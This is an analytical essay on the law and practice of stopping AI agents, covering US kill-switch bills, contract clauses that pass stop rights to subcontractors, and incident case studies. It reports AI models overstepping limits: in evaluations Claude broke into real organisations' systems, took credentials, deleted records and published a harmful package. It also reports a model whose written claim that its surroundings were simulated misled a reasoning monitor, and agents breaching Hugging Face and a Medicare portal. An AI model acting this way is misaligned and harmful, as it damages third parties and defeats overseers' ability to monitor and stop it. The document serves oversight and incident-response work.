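Businesses outside the United States had little recourse. The Mondaq commentary notes that British users lost the models without warning. Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend service when the law prohibits it from providing it, and exclude liability for the customer's resulting losses. Britain's own export-control powers might cover AI, but they would not directly prevent a British company from using British technology at home. One member of parliament therefore proposed letting the government order the shutdown of an AI system or the data centre running it. Ministers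 would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been compromised and was likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life.

### Bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three kinds of legislation on stopping AI, and they would put the decision in different hands.

| Bill | Status | Who could stop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and referred to a subcommittee | the Secretary of Homeland Security could order large AI companies to act |
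| Stop Rogue AI Act | introduced in the House on 15 September | organisations would get standards for controlling agents on their own networks |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senate version blocked from a fast-track vote on 16 September; separate House bill introduced on 24 September | the developer, under the Senate version |

Of the bills, the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the government the strongest power. It would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a specific account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify affected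 operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance itself, which goes further than the EU's chain of notifications.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within forty-eight hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within sixty days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

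The bill would cover few of the firms behind the refund agent. It applies to companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and only to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover the largest laboratories but not a small vendor, the parcel company or the subcontractor.

A covered incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage. At €8,000 an hour, and ignoring the exchange rate, the refund agent would take about seventeen months to cause that much damage. But the definition also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A lawyer could argue that this covers a runaway refund agent, although the bill's examples, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism,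 suggest something much worse. Perez finds other gaps. The power arises only after an incident, so imminent harm is not enough, and an order would have no expiry date or conditions for resuming service.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards, guidelines and best practices for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported the bill's announcement on 3 September, twelve days before it was introduced. The sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, are concerned about agents that employees switch on or that outside vendors bring in without the organisation's knowledge, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. Gottheimer wants organisations to be able to cut off an agent's access "the second something looks wrong". Of the three proposals, this bill would help the parcel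 company most directly, because it concerns agents on an organisation's own network. But a standard for cutting off an agent would not decide whether the subcontractor's night monitor may do so.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by its developer. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. The Senate could still take up the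 bill through its ordinary procedure. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a separate House bill of the same name eight days later.

In early October, ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* estimated that the president might not sign any such bill for months. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had already reported that the chance of action before the November elections was almost gone. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

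Gottheimer and Lawler introduced another bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would make a National Security Agency (NSA) review compulsory for powerful models before release or after substantial modification. The review might keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would not help anyone stop an agent already deployed. Federal advice on incidents, including the guide that NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued in October 2026, is voluntary, so it cannot give anyone the right to order a stop.

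### Perez's proposed duty to keep every stop working

Perez proposes that the law require anyone who controls a point where an agent can be stopped to maintain the ability to stop it there, and to do so when ordered. He lists six such points: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. Under such a law, the parcel company could hold the right to order a stop while the vendor had to keep a working way to carry it out.

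A supervising agency would also have emergency authority over cloud companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests. It could order them to interrupt a specified activity to avert serious and imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons for each order, limit disruption to other users, and set conditions for resuming the activity. Each order would expire after a short period unless renewed. Before deployment, the firms would have to agree on an interruption plan that binds every party whose cooperation a stop requires, including the subcontractor if a stop depends on its night shift.

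Perez expects some stops to fail, so he also wants the law to require a delay before certain irreversible actions. The payment company might hold refunds for a few hours before releasing the money. A stop at 03:00 could still block a bad refund from 02:10, though customers with valid claims would also have to wait.

Some evidence suggests that firms need such a duty. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. Perez's incident data suggest that the technical means to stop an agent is missing more often than the authority to do so.

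Critics doubt that kill switches are practical. Their objections are good against a single switch for all AI, but weaker against a duty on each firm to be able to stop the part it runs. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells tools for monitoring agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch would be like shutting down the internet globally. Rebholz himself advises companies to control their own agents and keep outside agents away from their systems.

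Disruption is a more serious problem. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a shutdown triggered too aggressively, or without clear standards, could itself cause economic harm. Perez would make each order specific, but that works only if the firm receiving it can isolate the activity. Anthropic could not isolate foreign users in June, and a cloud company may be no better able to isolate one refund agent among thousands of programs. Cutting the power or disabling processors would affect still more customers and do little more to stop the refunds than suspending the agent's account. The case for the duty is therefore strongest where a stop would affect only one agent, such as at its program or its connections to tools.

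Extra stop points also give impostors more targets. Perez accepts this and would require every stop order to include proof of the issuer's identity and authority, checked independently of the agent. The checks would have to be quick, since a half-hour identity check would remove most of the benefit of having a monitor awake to issue the order.

Voluntary cooperation avoids the cost of regulation, but Perez doubts that it is reliable. He cites the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group couldn't force members to do anything because they would quit. A subcontractor that isn't bound to a plan is equally free to refuse to cooperate.

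### The operator's authority over its own platform

The parcel company can shut an agent out of its own platform without waiting for any of this legislation. Its terms of service or its contract with the vendor can set out what an agent may do there and when access ends. Computer-access law supports the decision. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer "without authorization" and allows some victims to sue. EU countries have similar offences under a 2013 directive, at least where the intruder gets past a security measure.

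Amazon v. Perplexity concerns an agent that worked on a platform with a customer's permission but against the operator's wishes. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that Comet presented itself as an ordinary browser and that Perplexity got around a technical block after Amazon had told it to stop. Perplexity argued that the agent acted for the customer and could do what the customer was entitled to do.

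On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. She found Amazon likely to succeed in arguing that a customer's permission is not authorisation by Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put the injunction on hold later that month. Her ruling therefore supports the operator's authority but does not settle the question.

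The Ninth Circuit's decision in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) gives Amazon's position some support. Power Ventures used Facebook members' accounts with their permission, and continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. The court held that this continued access was unauthorised, but that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the Act. An operator that wants legal support should therefore tell the other firm clearly, in writing, that the agent's permission has ended, rather than rely on its terms alone.

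The parcel company's position is simpler than Amazon's in one respect, because the company gave the refund agent its account and no customer claims a right to send the agent in. Suppose the company suspends the account at 02:05 and emails the vendor. At 02:30 a subcontracted worker who hasn't seen the email notices that the agent has stopped and reconnects it with a spare credential. The worker has not knowingly defied anyone, which could matter under a law that punishes intentional unauthorised access. The company should therefore send the notice to the night shift as well as to the vendor's legal department.

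This authority covers only the parcel company's own platform. The company may close the agent's account there, but it may not break into the vendor's servers to stop the program, which could itself be unauthorised access. If the vendor holds the account with the payment company, the parcel company needs a contractual right to make the vendor revoke the credential, because computer-access law doesn't give it one.

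## How contracts pass the right to stop down to subcontractors

A contractual right to make the vendor revoke a credential works only against the vendor. A contract ordinarily binds only the firms that sign it, a rule lawyers call privity, so the parcel company's contract with the vendor doesn't bind the subcontractor.

Suppose the vendor opened the refund account with the payment company, so that closing the agent's account on the platform doesn't stop the money. At 02:10 the parcel company's duty manager rings the night monitor, whose dashboard has a pause button, and tells them to press it. The monitor's employer has promised the parcel company nothing, and the subcontract may require monitors to take instructions only from the vendor, in which case obeying the manager could put the employer in breach. The manager can ring the vendor instead. If nobody there answers, the refunds continue,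 although the parcel company may have a good claim for the money it loses.

If the subcontractor's monitor presses the stop button as a favour and the refunds prove genuine, the subcontractor is also at risk, because the parcel company has not promised to protect it from the vendor's complaints.

Privity has exceptions. Since 1999, for example, English law has allowed two firms to agree that an outsider may enforce a term of their contract. The vendor and the subcontractor could therefore give the parcel company a right to order a halt. But the parcel company and the vendor cannot impose a duty on the subcontractor without its agreement, so the duty has to appear in something the subcontractor has signed.

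### The customer's right to suspend the agent

Morgan Lewis's October 2025 note *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes "kill-switch" rights, which allow a customer to suspend an agent immediately if it behaves unpredictably or causes compliance risks, "even if the vendor disagrees". With such a right, the parcel company could stop the agent at 02:10 even if the vendor's engineer thought that a depot fire explained the refunds.

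A vendor could still dispute whether the conditions are met, for example by saying that an agent applying the parcel company's own badly worded policy is behaving predictably. A right to halt without giving a reason avoids that dispute. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, moved in this direction when it wrote a standard AI clause for its contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the June draft let the government suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", while the final version lets it suspend use "at any time".

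If the parcel company cannot suspend the agent directly, its right to suspend the agent is only a right to tell the vendor to do it. The contract then has to require the vendor to act within a set time. The contract still gives the parcel company no right against the subcontractor.

Many agent contracts don't go even this far. *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), by Faegre Drinker, another law firm, reports that vendors sell most agents on the standard terms for online software subscriptions, with little or no change. These terms typically promise only that the software will be available. An agent that pays 200 mistaken refunds an hour still counts as available until somebody pauses it, so a vendor that owes its customer compensation for downtime has a reason to leave it running. Faegre Drinker suggests adding measures such as error rates, and Morgan Lewis mentions duties to pause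 an agent that is producing bad results while still technically available. The parcel company should also make sure that a halt doesn't count as downtime.

The model developer's terms usually help the parcel company even less. Anthropic's terms on suspending service, for example, apply between Anthropic and its customer. If that customer is the vendor, the parcel company may lose its agent without any notice from Anthropic, and it has no contract under which to ask Anthropic to stop the agent. The vendor can partly fix this by promising to pass on Anthropic's notices and to revoke the parcel company's model key on request.

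### Flow-down clauses and direct undertakings

A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose a duty on its subcontractors. The parcel company has the vendor promise to halt the agent when told to and to include the same duty in every subcontract. The vendor then writes the duty into its contract with the night-monitoring firm. The EU AI Act requires written agreements with some suppliers, but only for high-risk systems, so the parcel company has to negotiate the clause itself for the refund agent.

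Copying the clause word for word into the subcontract can fail to pass on the customer's right to stop the agent. Suppose the main contract requires the supplier to halt the agent within five minutes of the customer's order. In the subcontract, the supplier is the monitoring firm and the customer is the vendor, so the copied clause would make the monitoring firm obey the vendor, which it probably had to do anyway. The subcontract must name the parcel company as a firm that may give the order, and should let it enforce the term. English commercial contracts often contain a standard sentence excluding outsiders' rights, and leaving it in would prevent the parcel company from enforcing the term.

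If the vendor forgets the clause, the subcontractor has no duty to halt anything, and the parcel company can only bring a claim against the vendor. The same can happen one level down if the monitoring firm hires someone else for weekends. The parcel company can reduce this risk by asking to see the signed subcontracts, with the prices blacked out, before the agent goes live.

The parcel company can avoid relying on the vendor's drafting by using a direct undertaking, a short agreement in which the subcontractor promises the parcel company that its staff will halt the agent on the parcel company's order. The vendor should also sign it and release the subcontractor from any conflicting instruction. Otherwise the subcontractor's staff may receive an order to stop from the parcel company and an order to continue from the vendor, each backed by a valid contract. The agreement can resolve this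 by providing that an order to stop prevails until the parcel company and the vendor have spoken.

In return, the subcontractor will most likely want protection from claims if a halt made in good faith turns out to be unnecessary. Granting this is reasonable for a firm that supplies one night shift. But a laboratory with thousands of business customers is unlikely to sign undertakings with all of its customers' customers, so the parcel company has to rely on the vendor's control of the model key.

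### Approval, emergency contacts and audits

A right to approve subcontractors lets the parcel company reject a monitoring firm that won't accept a duty to halt the agent. This right is most useful before the firm starts work, and it can't stop an agent that is already paying refunds. A right to be told about new subcontractors is weaker. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the GSA's June draft required 30 days' notice before a contractor added or replaced a firm in the supply chain. With notice alone, the parcel company might learn that the new night shift can't pause the agent and be unable to prevent the change.

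Contracts can also list emergency contacts and set response times according to how serious the problem is. If the vendor promises to respond within an hour, an email acknowledging the complaint at 03:09 may meet that promise, even though the refunds have cost almost €8,000 more by then. The contract should instead measure the time until the last refund goes out. The contact list should give a telephone number that someone has to answer, plus a deputy's, because a named engineer may be on holiday or may have left the firm.

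An audit can show in advance whether these arrangements work. Faegre Drinker notes that standard rental terms usually let the vendor check whether the customer is complying with its licence, but don't let the customer audit the vendor's systems. Even a negotiated right to audit the vendor may not extend to its subcontractors. The parcel company needs the subcontractor's agreement to inspect the monitor's dashboard, through either a flow-down clause or a direct undertaking. The audit right should cover unannounced drills as well as documents.

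### Data-protection and financial rules

Data-protection law already requires one kind of flow-down clause. The refund agent uses customers' names, addresses and payment details, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Under Article 28, the vendor needs the parcel company's written authorisation before a subcontractor may process this data. If the authorisation is general, the vendor must tell the parcel company before adding or replacing a subcontractor, so that the parcel company can object. The vendor must also impose the same data-protection obligations on the subcontractor, and it remains fully liable to the parcel company if the subcontractor breaches them.

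Article 28 may provide an indirect way to halt the agent. It requires the vendor to process personal data only on the parcel company's documented instructions. The agent can't pay a refund without using a customer's details, so an instruction to stop using them would stop the refunds. But the article sets no deadline in minutes, and a telephone call at 02:10 is not a documented instruction until somebody writes it down. The duties also apply to the subcontractor only if it handles personal data, and a monitoring subcontractor that sees only the number of refunds an hour may not.

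Financial firms have more detailed rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers how banks, insurers and similar firms manage technology risks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) supplements it with rules on subcontracting technology services that support critical or important functions. If a bank bought an agent for such a function, it would have to decide before signing whether the vendor may subcontract the service at all. The contract would have to make the vendor responsible for what its subcontractors provide. The bank's management would remain ultimately responsible for managing the risks.

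The subcontractor must also grant the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the vendor does. The bank could then visit the monitoring firm and try the pause button. If the vendor wants to make a material change to its subcontracting, it must tell the bank in good time and wait until the bank approves or the notice period ends without an objection. The bank may include a right to terminate the contract if the vendor ignores an objection.

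None of these terms requires a subcontractor to halt an agent when the bank orders it. The rules are more about keeping services running, and one requires the vendor to maintain service throughout the chain if a subcontractor fails. A vendor could meet that duty with a backup model or a second server. A bank that wants the right to halt an agent has to add it to the contract, which should also state that a halt ordered by the bank is not a failure the vendor must work around. Termination is not a substitute, because it ends the whole contract and takes much longer than the bank has at 02:10.

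### The US stop-work order

American government contracts have long included a right to stop the work. The standard clause, *Stop-Work Order* (1989), is part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rules. It allows the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, to order the contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. The officer can give the order at any time, without showing that the contractor has done anything wrong, and the contractor must comply immediately. Before the period ends, the officer must either cancel the order or terminate the work it covers. The contractor can claim for the extra time and cost.

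The clause mentions only "the Contractor". It gives the officer no authority over a subcontractor, so a contractor that depends on one needs a subcontract that gives it a matching right to stop work. Without that right, the officer could order the contractor to stop work that the contractor has no power to stop.

The parcel company couldn't copy the clause unchanged either. It would want to give orders by telephone and confirm them in writing afterwards, and more than one person would need the authority to give them. It would also have to define "work". Watching the agent is part of the vendor's work, so an order to stop all work could send the night monitor home with the 04:00 batch still waiting. The parcel company needs the agent to stop while the people keep working. The FAR clause allows partial stops, so careful wording could provide for this.

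### The GSA's AI clause

The GSA's 2026 clause makes a contractor responsible for firms further down the supply chain, although its wording changed considerably over the year. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did this most directly. If a contractor supplied or used an AI system that a "service provider" owned or ran, the contractor was responsible for that provider's compliance with the clause. A service provider was any firm that provided, operated or licensed the system without being a party to the government's contract, even if it was not a subcontractor. This would have included a laboratory whose model the contractor used.

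In June the GSA proposed four sets of flow-down terms, for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, no longer defines those roles. Will reports that the main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that contractors may have to meet the requirements even when they don't control the underlying model, and may depend on the model's provider to tell them about changes and incidents. So if the parcel company were a federal agency, the vendor would have trouble excusing a breach by blaming the laboratory.

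The duties now pass to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, but only to the extent that they handle government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the definition of a subcontractor includes suppliers to other subcontractors, so the duties can reach firms several levels down. The clause would cover the night-monitoring firm if its staff could see refund records. If their dashboard showed only an hourly total and a pause button, the clause probably wouldn't cover the firm, though its staff could still stop the agent.

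Bruce Andrews, an Nvidia executive, told the GSA that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That makes sense for keeping data confidential, which is the main purpose of the clause. But the duty to stop an agent should apply to whoever has the controls, whether or not they see any data.

The clause is also vague about how a stop would happen. The government may suspend "use" of the model, which allows an agency to stop using it but doesn't explicitly require a subcontractor to take the agency's orders. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* quotes a requirement for "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A pause button might satisfy this, but the requirement sets no limit on how long it can take to work. The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation after learning of it, and in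 that time the refund agent would pay out €576,000.

The government has the advantage that its clause overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service. The March draft also used this power to limit other firms' decisions. It barred the AI from refusing to produce output because of a contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies". Letson and colleagues found the same prohibition in the June draft. A laboratory that blocked requests under its own safety policy could have put the contractor in breach. The parcel company shouldn't ask for a similar prohibition, because the vendor or the laboratory may notice a dangerous fault before the company does.

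### Terms for the refund agent

Unlike the government, the parcel company can't override its vendor's terms, but it can negotiate a short list of its own before it signs. The vendor would accept these terms in the main contract and repeat them in the subcontract, and both contracts would name the parcel company. The monitoring firm would also sign a direct undertaking to the parcel company. In plain words, the terms could read as follows.

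1. The parcel company's duty manager, the vendor's on-call engineer and the night monitor may each halt refunds at any hour, without giving a reason or asking the others.
2. The monitor must halt refunds if the agent pays fifty within fifteen minutes and no depot has reported an incident.
3. The vendor and the monitoring firm must obey a halt order from the parcel company. If two orders conflict, the order to halt prevails.
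4. The vendor gives the monitor a button that can halt refunds but cannot restart them. It takes effect before the next refund, even if the agent is halfway through a list.
5. Anyone who receives an order by telephone checks it by ringing back the caller's number on the shared contact list. The check counts towards the time limit.
6. The time limit for halting refunds runs until the last refund has gone out.
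7. A halt does not count as downtime and does not reduce the monitoring firm's fee.
8. The vendor may not change the monitoring firm until the parcel company has approved the new one and the new one has signed these terms and passed a drill.
9. The parcel company may inspect both firms' records of halts and hold drills without warning.

The contract would then set out who acts and how quickly.

| Event | Who must act | Time limit | Who must hear of it |
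|---|---|---|---|
| The refunds reach the limit in term 2, or the parcel company orders a halt | The monitor halts refunds | 3 minutes | The duty manager and the on-call engineer, within 10 minutes |
| The monitor doesn't answer, or the button fails | The on-call engineer shuts down both agents and suspends their payment credentials | 10 minutes from the first call | The duty manager, immediately |
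| The engineer doesn't answer either | The payment company freezes the refund account at the duty manager's request | 15 minutes from the first call | The vendor's management, within an hour |
| Any halt has taken effect | The engineer cancels scheduled refunds and lists the messages the agent has sent | 30 minutes from the halt | The duty manager, who rings the depots |
| The laboratory suspends the model | The vendor passes on the notice | 15 minutes after the vendor learns of it | The duty manager |

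If the monitor halts the agent within the limit, the cost is at most €400. It rises to about €1,330 if the engineer has to step in and takes the full ten minutes, and to €2,000 if the payment company imposes a freeze at fifteen minutes. Term 6 gives the vendor a reason to make its tokens expire sooner, because a token that stays valid for half an hour would put the vendor in breach even if the monitor pressed the button immediately.

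The freeze is the least certain of these steps. The payment company also has no contract with the parcel company, so it has to agree in advance to accept the duty manager's order, and the vendor has to authorise it to do so. If the payment company refuses, the parcel company can open the refund account in its own name and give the agent a credential for it. It could then suspend that credential at 02:10 without needing a promise from the vendor or the subcontractor.

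## What happened when agents had to be stopped

The terms proposed for the refund agent give the night monitor three minutes to halt it. Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, and found that in most reported incidents nobody stopped the system. His study covers many incidents briefly. Four cases that companies and governments have described in more detail help explain why stops come late.

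### Perez's study of 1,400 incidents

Perez worked from the May 2026 version of the database, which held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. They first assessed whether AI was central to the harm, which ruled out 187 incidents. For each of the remaining 1,213, they recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had registered in advance.

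No stop occurred in 972 incidents, about 80% of the total. An intervention counted as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident counts as having no stop because the docking came after the harm.

People and institutions brought about most of the 241 stops that did occur.

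| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer, withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system worked in real time | 32 |

Only the bottom row resembles a kill switch.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing switch or legal power but did not. In the other 632, a means of stopping the system was possible but did not exist. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Researchers and litigants documented its errors and racial skew, and the courts could have stopped using it, but no institution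 had the job of reviewing or suspending it. The study classed no incident as impossible to stop.

For agents, the pattern reverses, and technology is missing more often than legal authority. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. Among agentic incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology and 5 lacked the authority. But those 30 systems included 15 vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. A self-driving car that can't recognise a hazard needs technology that nobody has built yet, whereas the parcel company can already suspend an account. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about agents that do office work.

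Perez's figures for agentic incidents bear more directly on the refund agent. Of the 120 agentic incidents in the study, 38 ended in a stop and 82 did not. Subtracting the 35 that had no stop leaves 47 in which somebody had a usable stop and didn't use it. That is 57% of the unstopped agentic incidents, compared with 35% of all unstopped incidents. The most common failure with agents was therefore an unused stop, although this category includes people who never noticed the problem as well as people who hesitated.

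These numbers are uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been possible. Perez considers the autonomy labels the least reliable. He re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which both models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The figure of 506 depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is that software can't reliably screen such content would classify many of those incidents as technical.

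The database also contains only reported incidents. If a night monitor stops an agent after ten bad refunds, no newspaper will write about it, so successful stops are probably more common than the study suggests. The May version predates the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that summer.

### Anthropic and Irregular

The best example of a stop involving outsourced work comes from July 2026. Irregular, a security company, builds tests of how well AI models can hack and helps laboratories run them. In the tests at issue, Claude had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two firms. Claude then broke into the real systems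 of three organisations.

Anthropic was both the model developer and the customer, and Irregular was its contractor. These were tests of models rather than a deployed service, but Anthropic relied on another firm's set-up much as the parcel company relies on its vendor's.

Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs, found some that might have reached the internet, and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July it had identified six affected runs in three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

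In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. That brought the total to seven runs and put the first known break-in about six months before the halt. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the halt prevented further incidents but came too late to interrupt any of these.

In the most serious of the July incidents, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that Claude had also deleted records. If Anthropic had noticed the January run at the time and halted the tests, it would have prevented this incident and the other two in its first disclosure.

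Both firms could have stopped a run earlier. Anthropic could halt its own evaluations, as it did on 23 July, and needed nobody else's permission. Irregular could disable an evaluation, and later did. It had authority over the environment it had built, but its contract with Anthropic is not public, so it is unclear whether Irregular's staff could end a customer's run without asking.

According to Anthropic, neither firm knew about the open connection until the July review, so neither knew to use this power before then. Irregular could have checked whether its machines reached the internet, and Anthropic could have asked for that check before promising Claude a closed network. Each firm may have relied on the other to check.

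However, the logs from all four runs of the most serious incident show that Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real. Somebody reading them during the runs might have had hours to act. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why that is hard. A hacking test is supposed to look like an attack, so ordinary security alarms go off constantly. Irregular runs thousands of simulations for a model, typically within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This is a good argument against relying on people to read everything, but a weaker one against an alarm for outside connections, at least in a test where both firms expect none. Irregular does want controlled internet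 access in some tests for realism, and for those the firms would have to agree on a list of permitted destinations.

A false account of events can also mislead an automatic monitor. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the incidents, those that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Whoever watches an agent therefore needs evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a network log or, for the refund agent, the payment company's records.

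One of the models, an internal research model, ended its attack by itself after concluding that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued the attack. In the January incident, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Developers shouldn't count on an agent to stop itself, but they can at least give it a working way to quit.

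The fastest outside intervention came from PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Mythos 5 had published a harmful package there, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after roughly an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run the package. PyPI had the ability and authority to remove the package from its own platform, and didn't need to know that a test was under way. It had no control over Claude, which had already obtained a security company's credentials and used them to get further into that company's systems.

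Anthropic's halt was also incomplete, because it applied only to Anthropic's runs. Irregular used the same evaluation with several customers, and some of those customers' models attacked the same real domain. Only Irregular could disable the evaluation for all of them, but Anthropic didn't tell it about the incidents until four days after halting its own tests. Another laboratory could have run the evaluation in the meantime. Irregular says it fixed the problem before the first public disclosure, on 30 July, but doesn't say when it made the fix. Anthropic could have called Irregular on 23 July and asked it to suspend the evaluation, which would have delayed testing by a few days. Anthropic might reply that it needed to confirm what had happened before raising an alarm, but both firms could have checked during the suspension.

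The same applies to the refund agent. If the parcel company finds a fault in the vendor's program and closes the agent's account, the vendor's other clients are still exposed to the fault until somebody tells the vendor.

Observers disagree about how far to generalise from the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* attributes them to a failure in the evaluation supply chain, since a single partner built all four tests. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned after the July disclosures that reports from two laboratories in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The supply-chain explanation accounts for the open connection but not for the models' conduct. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that its models had also reasoned with a bias towards continuing and acted recklessly.

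Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. Irregular plans to use a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers, monitor logs better and share information faster. It has not named anyone with the authority to halt a run in its published plans, and doing so would be useful.

### Hugging Face

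Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems without being warned. The attack took place over a weekend and involved tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, reports that the company detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI. This took a few days at most, and a security team reading tens of thousands of actions by hand would probably have needed longer.

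Hugging Face controlled its own platform and was entitled to shut the agents out, even though it did not know what kind of model they used. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company had not determined whether the agents used a hosted model or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run. A laboratory that hosts a model can cut off the agents using it, but there may be nobody to contact when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

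Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and it took four days to recognise them as its own. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before those four days began, so the delay did little further damage there, though it could have harmed another target.

The intruders got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. When it disclosed the attack, the company had found no sign of tampering with the public models that customers download, and was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. Earlier detection might have protected some of the datasets and credentials, but no one has published an estimate of the harm the delay caused.

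### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance scheme, Medicare, did not notice for almost three months that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

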